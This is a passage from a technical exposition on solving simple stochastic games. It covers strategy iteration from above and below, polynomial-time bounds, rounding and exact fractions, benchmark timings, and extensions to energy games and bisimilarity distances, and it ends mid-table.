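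At a node v where z⁻ exceeds L, u(v) cannot be −H. If it were, z⁻(v) would be y(v) − W/2, which is at most L(v). The lower cut-off therefore plays no role at v, and s(v, w) + u(w) ≥ u(v) holds for Max's new move, or for every move if v belongs to Min. Inserting the definitions gives

ρ(v, w) + β · z⁻(w) − z⁻(v) = s(v, w) + u(w) − u(v) + (1 − β)(H − u(w)).

The first three terms on the right add up to at least 0, and the last term is at least 0 because u never exceeds H. Since q ≥ z⁻ at w, the inequality for q follows. The same argument with the players exchanged proves U' ≤ z⁺.

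### Why polynomially many rounds are enough

Lu and colleagues show that the number of halvings needed to bring a gap to 0 does not grow with the number of digits in the rewards and β, because a gap can only take certain sizes. This needs a proof because halving alone does not bring a gap to 0, and the smallest possible nonzero gap may be tiny if the rewards and β have many digits.

With both strategies fixed and no chance moves, the token returns to a node it has already visited within n moves and then repeats a cycle forever. Each reward on the path before the cycle contributes βʰ · ρ to the total, where h is the number of moves before the reward is first collected. Each reward on a cycle of length b contributes βʰ · ρ/(1 − βᵇ), since it recurs every b moves. With n nodes and m possible moves, there are mn(n + 1) possible contributions. Every total is a sum of at most n of them, so every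 gap W is a sum of at most 2n contributions, each with a plus or minus sign.

Combinations of so few numbers leave large ranges empty. Suppose the only possible contributions were 1 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a gap could combine at most ten of them. A positive gap is between about 1 and 10 if its 1s don't cancel out, and between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹ if they do. If the gap at least halves each time, it can take at most four values in each range, so it reaches 0 after at most eight positive values, even though 1 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ are 332 halvings apart.

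The general case works the same way. All positive gaps lie in at most mn(n + 1) ranges, and the number of digits in the ratio between a range's two ends is polynomial in n and m, regardless of the rewards and β. Each range can contain only polynomially many gaps from one run, so the number of rounds is polynomial. For ten nodes with two moves each, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 10¹⁰ rounds. Like Mei and colleagues' bound, this is far more than the number of pairs of strategies, and no pair can recur because the gap shrinks in every round.

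Each round must also take polynomial time. Computing L and U is simple because the best reply in a game without chance moves is a path followed by a repeated cycle, and a program can find the best path and cycle for each pair of lengths. Solving the equation in step 3 is harder because its right-hand side is non-expansive but not a contraction, so applying it repeatedly need not converge.

Lu and colleagues first replace the surpluses and H with short whole numbers that preserve the outcome of every relevant comparison. They then compute an approximate solution, read off the moves and cut-offs that determine it, and use a linear program to find an exact solution with the same moves and cut-offs. The formula for this solution also works with the original numbers. A β very close to 1 does not slow the computation, because β appears only in the surpluses. Such a β does make Hansen and colleagues'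 bound for ordinary strategy iteration useless.

### Adding random nodes

To handle chance moves, Lu and colleagues remove one random node at a time. They replace the node with a sink with an unknown payoff t, solve the remaining game, and compare t with the average of the successors' values in that game. With a discount, the average minus t falls strictly as t rises, so it is 0 at exactly one t, the node's true value.

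In the small game, we can ignore the discount and replace r by a sink with value t. If t is at most 4/5, m and x both have value t. The average at r is then t/2 + 1/10, which exceeds t by 1/10 − t/2. This difference is 0 when t = 1/5.

The algorithm runs the solver for the smaller game with t as a symbol instead of searching for t numerically. When the solver must compare two expressions, such as t and 4/5, the algorithm finds the value of t where they are equal and tests it. At t = 4/5, the average at r is 1/2, which is less than t, so the true t must be below 4/5, and the solver continues with that answer. Each comparison requires solving the smaller game once more, so each random node roughly squares the number of operations.

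With k random nodes, the total is N^O(2ᵏ) operations, where N is the size of the graph. To get from discounted games to mean-payoff games, Lu and colleagues compute a discount factor β so close to 1 that an optimal pair of strategies for β remains optimal for every discount factor between β and 1. Such a pair is also optimal for the long-run average.

For k = 0, the bound is polynomial. This settles the complexity of deterministic mean-payoff games, which Bodirsky and colleagues still described as a famous open problem, and, through a known reduction, that of parity games. The bound is less useful for larger k, because with ten random nodes the exponent of N is already a multiple of 1,024. Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier bounds for simple stochastic games, 2^O(k) times a polynomial, are stronger. The new result, however, covers all stochastic mean-payoff games, and the number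 of operations does not depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

### A polynomial algorithm for any number of random nodes

Step 3 solves its equation approximately, using a procedure for a much more general problem. Lu and colleagues prove that, for any function f on d coordinates that is non-expansive in the maximum norm, the procedure finds a point that f moves by at most 2⁻ᵖ in every coordinate, in time polynomial in d and p. Their proof also shows that, if f is a contraction with factor β, the procedure finds a point within 2⁻ᵖ of the fixpoint, in time polynomial in d, p and the number of digits of 1 − β.

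The algorithm is adapted from a procedure in OpenAI's preprint on strongly polynomial linear programming. It uses only whether f raises or lowers each coordinate, and relies on that direction only at the coordinate farthest from the fixpoint. It assigns weights to a very large set of guesses about where the fixpoint lies, and increases the weights of guesses that agree with the observed directions. The weights determine the next point, and medians of the points found give the final answer. Many guesses always share the same weight, so the program can store them in groups.

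Soleymani and Farina had written that a polynomial algorithm for contractions would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games. With the procedure in hand, the remaining steps are the ones described above:

1. Choose ε so small that an approximation to within 2ε identifies each value among the possible fractions, and choose β so that the discount changes no value by more than ε.
2. Use the procedure to find the fixpoint of βV to within ε.
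3. Replace each number by the only possible fraction within 2ε of it.

Both ε and 1 − β are exponentially small but have only polynomially many digits, and evaluating βV takes a few maxima, minima and averages. The whole computation therefore takes polynomial time for any number of averaging nodes. By Andersson and Miltersen's equivalences, the same is true of turn-based stochastic parity, mean-payoff and discounted games.

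On 28 November 2026, Kalai listed among the new results a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Perfect information here means that the players take turns and see every move, as in simple stochastic games. Lu and colleagues' theorem covers games with a fixed number of random nodes. The algorithm Kalai listed, which uses contractions, takes more steps when the probabilities have more digits, while the number of operations in Lu and colleagues' theorem depends only on the graph.

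## Running the method: stopping games, rounding and measured performance

Multiplying V by a factor β just below 1 leaves only one fixpoint, and building the same discount into the game turns it into a stopping game. Before starting strategy iteration, we can either make this conversion or keep the game as it is.

### Converting the game into a stopping game

Condon's conversion gives every move a small probability ε of ending the game with payoff 0, and otherwise the token moves as before. The token survives k moves with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, so it cannot stay in a loop forever. At every node except the sinks, the new operator is (1 − ε) · V. This operator has at most one fixpoint. If the greatest difference between two fixpoints were d, applying the operator would leave a difference of at most (1 − ε)d, so d must be 0.

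With ε = 1/100, the equations of the small game become

m = 0.99 · min(x, 4/5), x = 0.99 · max(m, r), r = 0.99 · (m/2 + 1/10).

The values drop slightly:

| ε | m | x | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/1000 | 0.1988 | 0.1990 | 0.1992 |
| 1/100 | 0.1885 | 0.1904 | 0.1923 |

From m, the token takes six moves on average to reach the 1/5 sink, so the value of m falls by a fraction of about 6ε. The false fixpoint no longer exists. If ε is 1/100 and Min starts by moving from m to the 4/5 sink, the first evaluation gives x a value of only 0.784. Min therefore switches, and the next evaluation gives the values in the last row.

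Any positive ε removes the surplus fixpoints, but recovering the original values requires a small ε. If r led to the 1/5 sink with probability one in a million, a play from m would last about three million moves, and ε would have to be far below one in three million. Condon used the fact that values are fractions to find a bound that covers every game. In a game with n nodes, fair coin flips and payoffs of 0 and 1, the denominators are at most 4ⁿ. Two different fractions with such denominators are at least 1/16ⁿ apart, so if the conversion changes each value by less than half of that, the original value is the nearest such fraction to the changed value. In the small game the denominators are at most 10, and the nearest such fraction to 0.1988 is 1/5.

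The bound makes the conversion impractical. Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games*, point out that ε must be much smaller than 4⁻ⁿ, so at 27 nodes it is below ordinary machine precision. In the usual 64-bit format, 1 − 4⁻²⁷ rounds to exactly 1, so the program would still be solving the original game.

The conversion also makes the game larger. With only fair coins available, each move needs a chain of flips that ends the game if every flip comes up heads. A probability of 4⁻²⁷ takes 54 flips, so a game with 27 nodes and two moves per node needs 2,916 additional nodes. Auger and colleagues say that this growth rules out the conversion in real applications. A program that accepts arbitrary probabilities doesn't need the chains, but it still has to handle the tiny ε.

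Getting exact values from a converted game takes less computation if the strategies that strategy iteration returns are evaluated once in the original game. In the small game, the strategies for ε = 1/100 are already optimal, and the evaluation gives 1/5 everywhere. The strategies may not be optimal when ε is too large. Suppose Max could also move from x to a sink with value 0.195. Moving to r is better in the original game, where r is worth 0.2, but with ε = 1/100 the longer route through r loses so much value that Max chooses the sink. Evaluated in the original game, this strategy gives 0.195 at x and 0.1975 at r, so Max can still improve by switching to r, and ordinary strategy iteration can continue from there. In that case, the conversion has only supplied a starting strategy. Neither direction needs a conversion to supply one, since iteration from above has its correction step and iteration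 from below has its graph search.

### Exact fractions and rounding errors

Without the conversion, the denominators are often much smaller than 4ⁿ. For payoffs of 0 and 1, Auger and colleagues bound them by qᵏ, where k is the number of averaging nodes and the probabilities at those nodes have denominators of at most q. If the payoffs have a common denominator C, the bound becomes C · qᵏ. For the small game, the bound is 5 · 2 = 10, and all values in the evaluations so far have been multiples of 1/10. For a game with payoffs of 0 and 1 and 27 nodes, 9 of them fair coin flips, the bound is 2⁹ = 512, while 4²⁷ is about 1.8 · 10¹⁶.

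A program that calculates with fractions therefore needs about 300 decimal digits for the values of a game with 1,000 coin flips. This is slow but feasible, and it lets the program detect ties exactly. Floating-point numbers have only about 16 significant digits, and their errors can make strategy iteration go wrong in both directions.

In iteration from below, a rounding error can make a tied choice look like an improvement. If the program computes 0.2000000000000001 for m and 0.2 for r in the last round of the small game, Max switches from r to m, and the run can cycle forever, as it would if Max switched on ties.

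Ignoring differences below some tolerance, the obvious remedy, can hide a real improvement. In the version where r leads to the 1/5 sink with probability one in a million, suppose Max starts by moving from x to m. Then m is worth 0 and r is worth 0.0000002. With a tolerance of one millionth, the program treats this as a tie, halts and reports 0 at m and x, although the true value of both is 0.2.

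The bound on the denominators gives a safe tolerance. Two different values in one evaluation differ by at least g = 1/(C · qᵏ). If every computed value is within g/4 of the exact one, equal values appear to differ by less than g/2 and different values by more, so g/2 separates them. In the game just described, g is 1/(5 · 10⁶) = 0.0000002, the difference that the program failed to detect. A tolerance of g/2 = 0.0000001 would have been right. With 50 fair coin flips, however, g is about 9 · 10⁻¹⁶, which is too close to the precision of the computed numbers.

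Rounding is most dangerous in the final test of the iteration from above. At the false fixpoint (4/5, 4/5, 1/2), the decrease set contains m and x because x has the same value as the 4/5 sink. If the program computes 0.8000000000000001 for x, the sink becomes the only best successor of m. The search then deletes m and then x, which leaves the decrease set empty, so the program certifies 4/5 at a node whose true value is 1/5.

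A reasonable compromise is to run the rounds in floating point and check the result with fractions. Once both strategies are known, solving a single system of linear equations gives the exact values.

### Checking a finished run

Given numbers a and strategies σ and τ, the complete check is short:

1. At every node, including the sinks, V(a) = a.
2. No choice is improvable: σ(v) has the largest number among the successors of each Max node v, and τ(v) the smallest among those of each Min node.
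3. The decrease set of a is empty.

Checking the first two conditions takes one pass over the edges. In a stopping game, they are enough to verify both the values and the strategies. In other games, the third condition is needed even after a run from below. In theory such a run can halt only at the true values, but the program may contain a mistake. For example, if it skipped the graph search before the linear program, it would report (4/5, 4/5, 1/2) with Max moving from x to m, which satisfies the first two conditions but fails the third.

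After a run from above, the order of deletions in the last test supplies σ. If σ comes from somewhere else, it must be checked separately, because an empty decrease set proves that the numbers are right but not that σ achieves them. Auger and colleagues' condition for this is that a must be 0 at exactly those nodes where Min can hold Max to 0 against σ. A graph search finds these nodes without comparing any values, so rounding cannot affect the result. At the false fixpoint, with Max moving from x to m, the search finds m and x, so their numbers should be 0 instead of 4/5.

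Evaluating the two strategies separately is another check, and it also works with approximate numbers. We have μV_σ ≤ μV ≤ μV_τ. If the two evaluations agree, both strategies are optimal, and otherwise the gap between them bounds the error. For the strategies that go with the false fixpoint, the evaluations give 0 and 4/5 at m.

### Value iteration with error bounds

Ordinary value iteration maintains a lower bound on the value but no upper bound. According to *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, the model checker PRISM-games stopped when two successive approximations were close, despite the risk of a large error. Bounded value iteration, the main practical rival of strategy iteration, also maintains an upper bound U. It applies V to both bounds, deflates U on loops where it would otherwise get stuck, and halts when the bounds are within a chosen distance of each other.

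In the small game, deflating after every step lowers U at m and x to U at r:

| Step | Lower bounds at m, x, r | Upper bound at all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.2125 |
| 54 | 0.1999992 at all three | 0.2000000 |

After 54 steps the bounds are less than one millionth apart. Strategy iteration from below needs two evaluations for the exact answer.

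Bounds can also determine values exactly. In a game with ten fair coin flips and payoffs of 0 and 1, the values have denominators of at most 1,024. Once the bounds at a node are less than 9 · 10⁻⁷ apart, only one such fraction lies between them, and it is the node's value. By a similar argument, a strategy σ is optimal if it guarantees every value to within 4⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of coin flips. *Solving simple stochastic games with few coin toss positions* used the stricter threshold 2⁻⁵ᵏ for the same purpose. With many coin flips, the required precision is unattainable.

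The bounds show when convergence is slow but do not speed it up. In the game with the one-in-a-million exit, the lower bound still needs millions of laps. *Sound* value iteration deals with such loops by extrapolating. For each node it computes the expected payoff R collected in the first k moves and the probability S that the play is still undecided after them. If the play then kept returning to the same situation, the total would be R + SR + S²R + … = R/(1 − S). The smallest and largest of these ratios over all undecided nodes bound the expected payoff still to come.

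If both players follow their optimal strategies in the one-in-a-million game, each lap of three moves collects R = p/5 and continues with probability S = 1 − p, where p is the chance of leaving. The ratio R/(1 − S) is 1/5 at every node, whatever p is, so a single lap gives the exact values. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* reports similar gains on a small game with three undecided nodes, where bounded value iteration takes 685 steps and the new method takes 2. In games with end components, the algorithm sometimes has to delay a move to keep its upper bounds from rising. Across a set of benchmarks, the prototype needed about as many steps as bounded value iteration overall and did better on models with slow random loops.

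### Quadratic programming

Condon also described a method that avoids iterating over strategies or approximations. It searches for all the values at once by minimising a quadratic expression. For the small game, the constraints are m ≤ x, m ≤ 4/5, x ≥ m, x ≥ r and r = m/2 + 1/10, and the expression is

(m − x)(m − 4/5) + (x − m)(x − r).

The constraints make both products at least 0, and a product is 0 exactly when the number at its node equals the number at one of its successors. For example, at m = 0 and x = r = 1/10 the sum is 0.08, which is above 0 because m differs from the numbers at both of its successors. The minimum of the sum is 0, and the assignments that reach it are exactly the fixpoints of V. A stopping game has only one fixpoint, so minimizing the sum gives the game's values. In the small game, (4/5, 4/5, 1/2) also gives 0, so a solver may return the wrong values.

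Condon's version therefore required the conversion, along with two successors per node and fair coin flips. Using fair coin flips to reproduce one move with probabilities 3/9, 1/9 and 5/9 takes 14 extra nodes. On a model with 1,244 nodes, these transformations increased memory use from 120 MB to 10.5 GB.

Křetínský and colleagues remove the requirements. For each end component, they work out which exits each pair of strategies inside it reaches, then add a constraint that sets the nodes' values to the best result Max can enforce. For the loop between m and x, this gives x = r and m = min(r, 4/5), which leaves 1/5 as the only solution. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the size of the component, and one component of 201 nodes was already too large for their program.

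### Timings on random games

Baldan and colleagues also used their random games to time both directions of strategy iteration against value iteration from below, in MATLAB. Each node had up to half as many successors as there were nodes in the game. Value iteration stopped when the change in a step fell below 10⁻¹⁴, so its results had no guaranteed accuracy. Eggert repeated the comparison and added stopping games with two successors per node and only two sinks. The total times for 1,000 games with 100 nodes were:

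| Games | Value iteration | From above | From below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random payoffs, Baldan and colleagues | 19.5 s | 60.3 s | 50.9 s |
| Payoffs 0 or 1, Baldan and colleagues | 18.2 s | 34.8 s | 34.8 s |
| Random payoffs, Eggert | 2.7 s | 48.0 s | 15.9 s |
| Stopping games, Eggert | 150.8 s | 38.2 s | 45.1 s |

Value iteration is faster in the first three rows because about a quarter of the nodes in those games are sinks, so most plays end after a few moves. In the stopping games, the token can move for a long time before it reaches one of the two sinks, and value iteration took 193 steps per game on average. Strategy iteration took about 3.3 rounds from above and 3.5 from below, far fewer than the exponential worst case. It became faster than value iteration somewhere between 40 and 50 nodes.

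Neither direction is reliably faster. Eggert also varied how many nodes each player owned. This changed the number of rounds but hardly changed the total time, because each evaluation took longer when there were fewer rounds. This weakens the case for always improving the strategy of the player with fewer choices.

How the program finds the opponent's best reply can matter more. Using policy iteration instead of linear programming for this step reduced the running time of strategy iteration from above from 48.0 to 10.9 seconds on the random-payoff games, but increased it from 38.2 to 43.6 seconds on the stopping games.

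The two sets of experiments differ in how often iteration from above got stuck at a wrong fixpoint. In the random-payoff games with 100 nodes, Eggert counted 9 wrong fixpoints and Baldan and colleagues counted 751, although their descriptions of the games match, as do their numbers of nodes worth 0. Different starting strategies might explain the gap, but either way these counts don't reliably predict how often a new implementation will need the correction.

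Random games of this kind are also small and have little structure. Rudich, Rudich and Rue (2024), in *Simple Stochastic Stopping Games*, provide a generator and a benchmark library for stopping games and say that most known algorithms are fast in practice.

### Timings on verification models

Křetínský and colleagues tested larger games with their extension of PRISM-games 3.0. Their 34 models included case studies from verification with up to 480,464 nodes and several games built to be difficult. Each run had a limit of 15 minutes on a workstation with 64 GB of memory, and bounded value iteration used a target precision of 10⁻⁶. Some variants solved the game *by components*, splitting the graph into parts that the token cannot re-enter after leaving and working backwards from the sinks. The table gives selected times in seconds, with a dash where a method did not finish.

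| Model | Nodes | Bounded value iteration | Strategy iteration | Strategy iteration by components | Quadratic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two investors | 172,240 | 13 | 19 | 13 | – |
| Robot on a 10 × 10 grid | 400,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 98 |
| Robot on a 15 × 15 grid | 480,464 | – | 825 | – | – |
| Chain of 1,000 small end components | 3,002 | 151 | – | 3 | 7 |
| One large end component | 20,003 | 226 | – | – | – |
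| Markov chain with slow random loops | 61 | – | – | – | under 1 |

On most of the realistic models, value iteration and strategy iteration took almost the same time. Model size was a poor predictor of difficulty. With a different objective, the robot game on the 15 × 15 grid had the same number of nodes but took only one or two seconds. The number and size of the end components mattered more, as did slow random loops.

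We can learn little about strategy iteration itself from the last row, because PRISM evaluated the Markov chains in each round by value iteration, whose weakness the model was designed to expose. Solving the linear equations directly would have avoided this problem. The quadratic program got the right answer, but it failed on a version of the model with slightly longer chains because the probabilities became too small for its arithmetic.

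Working one component at a time cut strategy iteration's running time on the chain of 1,000 end components from 56 seconds to 3 when policy iteration was used to find the opponent's replies. The same approach made bounded value iteration fail on this model, because a small error carried over from each component to the next, and by the fifteenth component the remaining progress per step was below machine precision.

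Computing the upper bounds usually adds little time. Value iteration without them gave wrong results on three models, each off by more than 0.1. Condon's original quadratic program solved 3 of the 34 models, and the improved versions solved up to 25.

These timings are from 2022, so they don't include the polynomial-time algorithms of 2026. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* still states in 2025 that value iteration outperforms the alternatives in practice and is the most widely implemented method. For turn-based games, the measurements support the claim about implementation better than the claim about performance. PRISM-games 3.0 offered only variants of value iteration until Křetínský and colleagues added the other methods, and which method was faster then depended on the model.

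## The same procedure for other least-fixpoint equations

The proofs for both directions use only the facts that V is monotone and non-expansive, that it has finitely many nodes, and that fixing a strategy replaces each minimum or maximum by one of its entries. Baldan and colleagues generalize these properties into conditions under which any system of equations has a strategy iteration from above and one from below, even if it doesn't come from a game.

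### Values with truncated addition

The correction from above subtracts the same amount from several values, so the values need an arithmetic as well as an order. An *MV-chain* is a totally ordered set with a least and a greatest element, an addition ⊕ that stops at the greatest element, and a complement that reverses the order. There are two main examples:

- the interval [0, 1], where x ⊕ y = min(x + y, 1) and the complement of x is 1 − x;
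- the whole numbers {0, …, k}, where x ⊕ y = min(x + y, k) and the complement of x is k − x.

In both, truncated subtraction is x ⊖ y = max(x − y, 0). The formal definition requires the usual laws of addition, a complement that gives back the original element when applied twice, and the law (x ⊖ y) ⊕ y = (y ⊖ x) ⊕ x, where both sides equal the larger of x and y. The MV-chain must also be a complete lattice, which rules out the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For k = 1, an assignment uses only 0s and 1s, so it describes a set.

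A function f is non-expansive in this setting if the largest entry of f(b) ⊖ f(a) never exceeds the largest entry of b ⊖ a. This version of the condition implies that f is monotone. If b ≤ a, every entry of b ⊖ a is 0, so every entry of f(b) ⊖ f(a) is also 0, which means f(b) ≤ f(a).

### Decompositions and the two theorems

Let f be a function on assignments, with one coordinate for each unknown. A *min-decomposition* of f gives each coordinate y a finite set H(y) of monotone functions, called components here, such that

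f(a)(y) = the minimum of h(a) over all h in H(y).

A strategy C picks one component from each H(y), and f_C is the function that uses only the chosen components. In the game m = min(x, 4/5), x = max(m, r), r = m/2 + 1/10, the set H(m) contains the function that returns a(x) and the constant 4/5. H(x) and H(r) each contain a single component, the whole right-hand side of the equation. A *max-decomposition* is defined the same way with a maximum instead of a minimum, so here H(x) would have two components and H(m) one.

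Every monotone function has a trivial decomposition with a single component per coordinate. It is useless because its only strategy C gives f_C = f, so evaluating C means solving the original problem. A useful decomposition makes μf_C much easier to compute than μf.

The theorem for iteration from above assumes finitely many coordinates, a complete MV-chain, a non-expansive function f and a min-decomposition of f. Strategies now choose components of the decomposition instead of successors. Under these assumptions, the procedure from above ends with the least fixpoint μf after at most as many evaluations as there are strategies.

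The descent works for any monotone f on a complete lattice, and it reaches some fixpoint if there are finitely many strategies. Only the final test and the correction require f to be non-expansive.

Iteration from below uses a max-decomposition and changes a component only for a strict gain. It also ends with μf and needs no final test, but the proof that the values rise already relies on non-expansiveness. Baldan and colleagues require this of f and ask only that the components be monotone. Their proof, however, applies the post-fixpoint test to the function of the new strategy, so the components must be non-expansive as well. A single unknown a between 0 and 1 is enough to show why:

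f(a) = max(1/2, h(a)), with h(a) = min(2a, a + 1/4, 3/4).

This f is non-expansive because h is steep only where its values are below 1/2, and the maximum replaces those values with 1/2. The only fixpoint of f is 3/4. If Max starts with the constant 1/2, the evaluation gives 1/2, and Max switches to h because h(1/2) = 3/4 is larger. But the least fixpoint of h is 0, so the value falls to 0 and Max switches back. The values alternate between 1/2 and 0 forever. This cannot happen in the applications below, because all their components are non-expansive.

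The number of coordinates must be finite because the proof of the test uses the coordinates where a fixpoint exceeds μf by the most, and with infinitely many coordinates there may be no largest difference. Suppose that a token at node n = 1, 2, 3, … moves to a sink with payoff 0 with probability 1/(n + 1)², and otherwise to node n + 1. The true values are all 0, but a(n) = n/(n + 1) also solves the equations. Every node can reach the sink in one move, so the deletion rules leave an empty set and the test accepts the wrong solution. *A Monoidal View on Fixpoint Checks* (2023) extends the theory to some functions with infinite domains, but this chain shows that the test cannot work for all of them.

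### Energy games

In an energy game, a token moves forever along the edges of a finite graph, and each edge adds a positive or negative whole number to an energy level. Min wants to keep the level at 0 or above, and Max wants it to fall below 0. There are no chance moves. The problem is to find, for each node v, the least starting energy e(v) that Min needs.

To take an edge of weight w to a node v' and arrive with e(v') units, Min needs e(v') − w units beforehand, or 0 if that number is negative. So e is the least solution of

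- e(v) = the minimum of max(e(v') − w, 0) over the edges from v, if v belongs to Min;
- e(v) = the maximum of max(e(v') − w, 0) over the edges from v, if v belongs to Max.

The required energy can be infinite, and the whole numbers together with infinity do not form an MV-chain. Baldan and colleagues therefore use a construction by Dorfman, Kaplan and Zwick that makes all values finite. Let n be the number of nodes and W the largest absolute value of a weight. The construction first removes the nodes from which Max can reach a cycle of negative total weight through Max's nodes alone, since no amount of energy is enough there. It then gives every Min node an emergency exit, an edge of weight −2nW to a new node where play continues without using energy.

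All values are now at most k = 3nW, so the equations have a solution in {0, …, k}. If a finite amount of energy is enough in the original game, Min needs less than nW, because the worst path before a cycle has fewer than n edges. If no amount is enough, Min has to use an exit. The moves before the exit gain less than nW, so Min needs more than nW at the start. An original value is therefore infinite exactly when the new value is greater than nW.

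For example, take Min nodes u and v and a Max node z. The only edge from u goes to z and has weight −2. From z, Max can return to u with weight +2 or move to v with weight −1. At v there is a loop of weight +1. With n = 3 and W = 2, an exit costs 12 units, and the equations are

e(u) = min(e(z) + 2, 12), e(z) = max(e(u) − 2, e(v) + 1), e(v) = min(max(e(v) − 1, 0), 12).

Starting with the exits guarantees that the first evaluation is finite. The run from above is:

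| Step | u | z | v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate exits at u and v | 12 | 13 | 12 | v switches to its loop |
| Evaluate exit at u, loop at v | 12 | 10 | 0 | no switch; decrease set contains u and z |
| Subtract 9 on the set | 3 | 1 | 0 | u switches to z |
| Evaluate u to z, loop at v | 3 | 1 | 0 | decrease set is empty |

In the second row, moving from u to z seems to require 12 units, the same as the exit, because Max would return the token to u. The cycle between u and z has total weight 0, so it can support any value that is high enough. Max's other move, which requires 1 unit at z, limits the subtraction. Since all values are whole numbers, subtracting 1 would also have been safe and led to the same switch.

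For strategy iteration from below, suppose Max starts by moving from z to u. Min then needs 2 units at u and none at z or v. Moving to v would require 1 unit at z, so Max switches, and the next evaluation gives the final values 3, 1 and 0. Max's two moves now tie. Switching back to u would lower the values again, so the rule about ties is needed here too.

If the loop at v had weight −1 instead, the values with exits would be 12 at u, 13 at z and 12 at v. All of them exceed nW = 6, so the required energy in the original game is infinite at every node. The required energy is finite exactly when Min can keep the long-run average weight at 0 or above, so finding the nodes with infinite values is a deterministic mean-payoff problem. *Fast value iteration* (2021) explains this connection, using the opposite sign for weights.

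Here, value iteration from zero evaluates a strategy exactly, without linear programming, because the values are whole numbers between 0 and k and can rise only finitely often. It can still be slow, since a loop of weight −1 raises the value by only 1 per step until the exit gives a lower value.

Baldan and colleagues timed both directions on random games. They compared them with ordinary value iteration and with a version that raises one node at a time until its condition holds. The total times for 1,000 games with 80 nodes were:

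| Games | Value iteration | One node at a time | From above | From below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values finite | 0.59 s | 0.17 s | 14.79 s | 0.74 s |
| Infinite values allowed | 26.7 s | 4.96 s | 0.98 s | 19.41 s |

Adding the exits took another 1.07 seconds for the games in the second row. The better direction depends on where the values lie. In the first row, most values are far below the cost of the exits, from which the upper run starts. In the second row, about half of the nodes need infinite energy, so many values are close to that cost.

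Of the four methods, only iteration from below also produced an optimal strategy for Max. For energy games without an upper limit on stored energy, it coincides with an algorithm that Brim and Chaloupka developed directly for these games in *Using Strategy Improvement to Stay Alive* (2010).

### Distances between states of a probabilistic automaton

A *probabilistic automaton* has finitely many states, each with a label and a finite set of probability distributions over the next state. Each step picks any one of the current state's distributions and draws the next state from it. Such automata model parallel programs in which the order of the steps is unspecified.

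Two states are *bisimilar* if they have the same label and each can match every move of the other, so that they behave alike forever. A tiny change in one probability can break this equivalence, so researchers also measure how different two states are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata*, give an example with two gamblers who sometimes toss a coin to decide on a bet. One gambler's coin is fair and the other's slightly favours heads, and the distance between the gamblers is 1/100. They also prove that, for any measurable property of the sequence of labels, the highest probabilities of satisfying it from two states differ by at most the distance between the states, and so do the lowest.

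The distance between states with different labels is 1. Otherwise it depends on how well their moves match, and the matching has two levels. A *set-coupling* R pairs the distributions available at s with those available at t, so that each occurs in at least one pair. A *coupling* ω of two distributions μ and ν is a joint distribution over pairs of states whose first component has distribution μ and whose second has distribution ν. It works like a plan for moving the probability in μ to where ν needs it, with the distances as transport costs. The distances d are the least solution of

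d(s, t) = min over R of max over (μ, ν) in R of min over ω of Σ ω(u, v) · d(u, v).

We can read this as a game in which Min tries to show that the states are alike. Min chooses R, Max picks the pair of distributions in R that is hardest to match, Min chooses a coupling, and chance draws the next pair of states.

Two distributions can have infinitely many couplings, but a min-decomposition may have only finitely many components. Suppose that s moves to s or v with probability 1/2 each, t moves to t or v with probability 1/2 each, and only v has a different label. A coupling gives some probability p between 0 and 1/2 to each of the pairs (s, t) and (v, v), and 1/2 − p to each of (s, v) and (v, t). Since d(v, v) = 0 and the distances to v from s and t are 1, the expected distance is

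p · d(s, t) + 2 · (1/2 − p).

This is linear in p, so its minimum lies at p = 0 or p = 1/2. In general, the couplings of two distributions form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, and a linear function on a polytope attains its minimum at one of the finitely many vertices. The distances determine which vertex gives the minimum but do not change the set of vertices.

A strategy for Min therefore consists of a set-coupling for each pair of states and a vertex for each pair of distributions. If Min starts with p = 0 in the example, the first evaluation gives d(s, t) = 1. With p = 1/2, the expected distance would be only 1/2, so Min switches to p = 1/2. The equation becomes d(s, t) = d(s, t)/2, and the next evaluation gives the true distance, 0.

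The run can stop above the least fixpoint if free choices replace the coin flips. Let s choose between staying and moving to v, and let t do the same. Matching the two stays with each other and the two moves with each other gives d(s, t) = d(s, t), while matching each stay with the other state's move gives 1. If Min starts with the second matching, the evaluation gives d(s, t) = 1, and the first matching seems no better because it also gives 1 at this value. The run would then return the maximum distance for two states that behave identically. The decrease set contains the pair (s, t), and subtracting 1 from d(s, t) leads Min to switch to the first matching.

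Bacci and colleagues show that the distances are the values of a simple stochastic game, but this game can be exponentially larger than the automaton, so their algorithm avoids building it. The algorithm finds the best vertex by solving a transportation problem, a type of linear program with fast algorithms, without listing the other vertices. It chooses the set-coupling by pairing each distribution with the closest one on the other side.

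Their procedure is a case of the general iteration from above, except that it updates the set-coupling of only one pair of states per round. On 100 random automata with 50 states, it took 114 seconds on average. They gave value iteration slightly more time, but its error at the worst pair of states still averaged about 0.21. In these tests, the first fixpoint the procedure reached was already the least, but the procedure takes exponential time in the worst case.

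The distances also have a max-decomposition. The usual definition of the distance between two sets finds the closest match on the other side for each distribution at s or t, and returns the largest of these distances. The maximum is therefore on the outside, with one component for each distribution. If s and t have two distributions each, Max chooses among four components, while Min chooses among seven set-couplings and then also has to choose vertices. However, each evaluation from below has to find Min's best matches and couplings.

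### Greatest fixpoints

Some problems ask for the greatest fixpoint instead. Bisimilarity is one, as the largest relation whose pairs of states can match each other's moves. To find νf with the procedures above, replace every value by its complement. On [0, 1], the function that maps a to 1 − f(1 − a) is non-expansive whenever f is, and its least fixpoint is 1 − νf. The complement also turns each maximum into a minimum, so the two directions exchange roles:

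| Fixpoint | Direction | Player who switches | Extra test |
|---|---|---|---|
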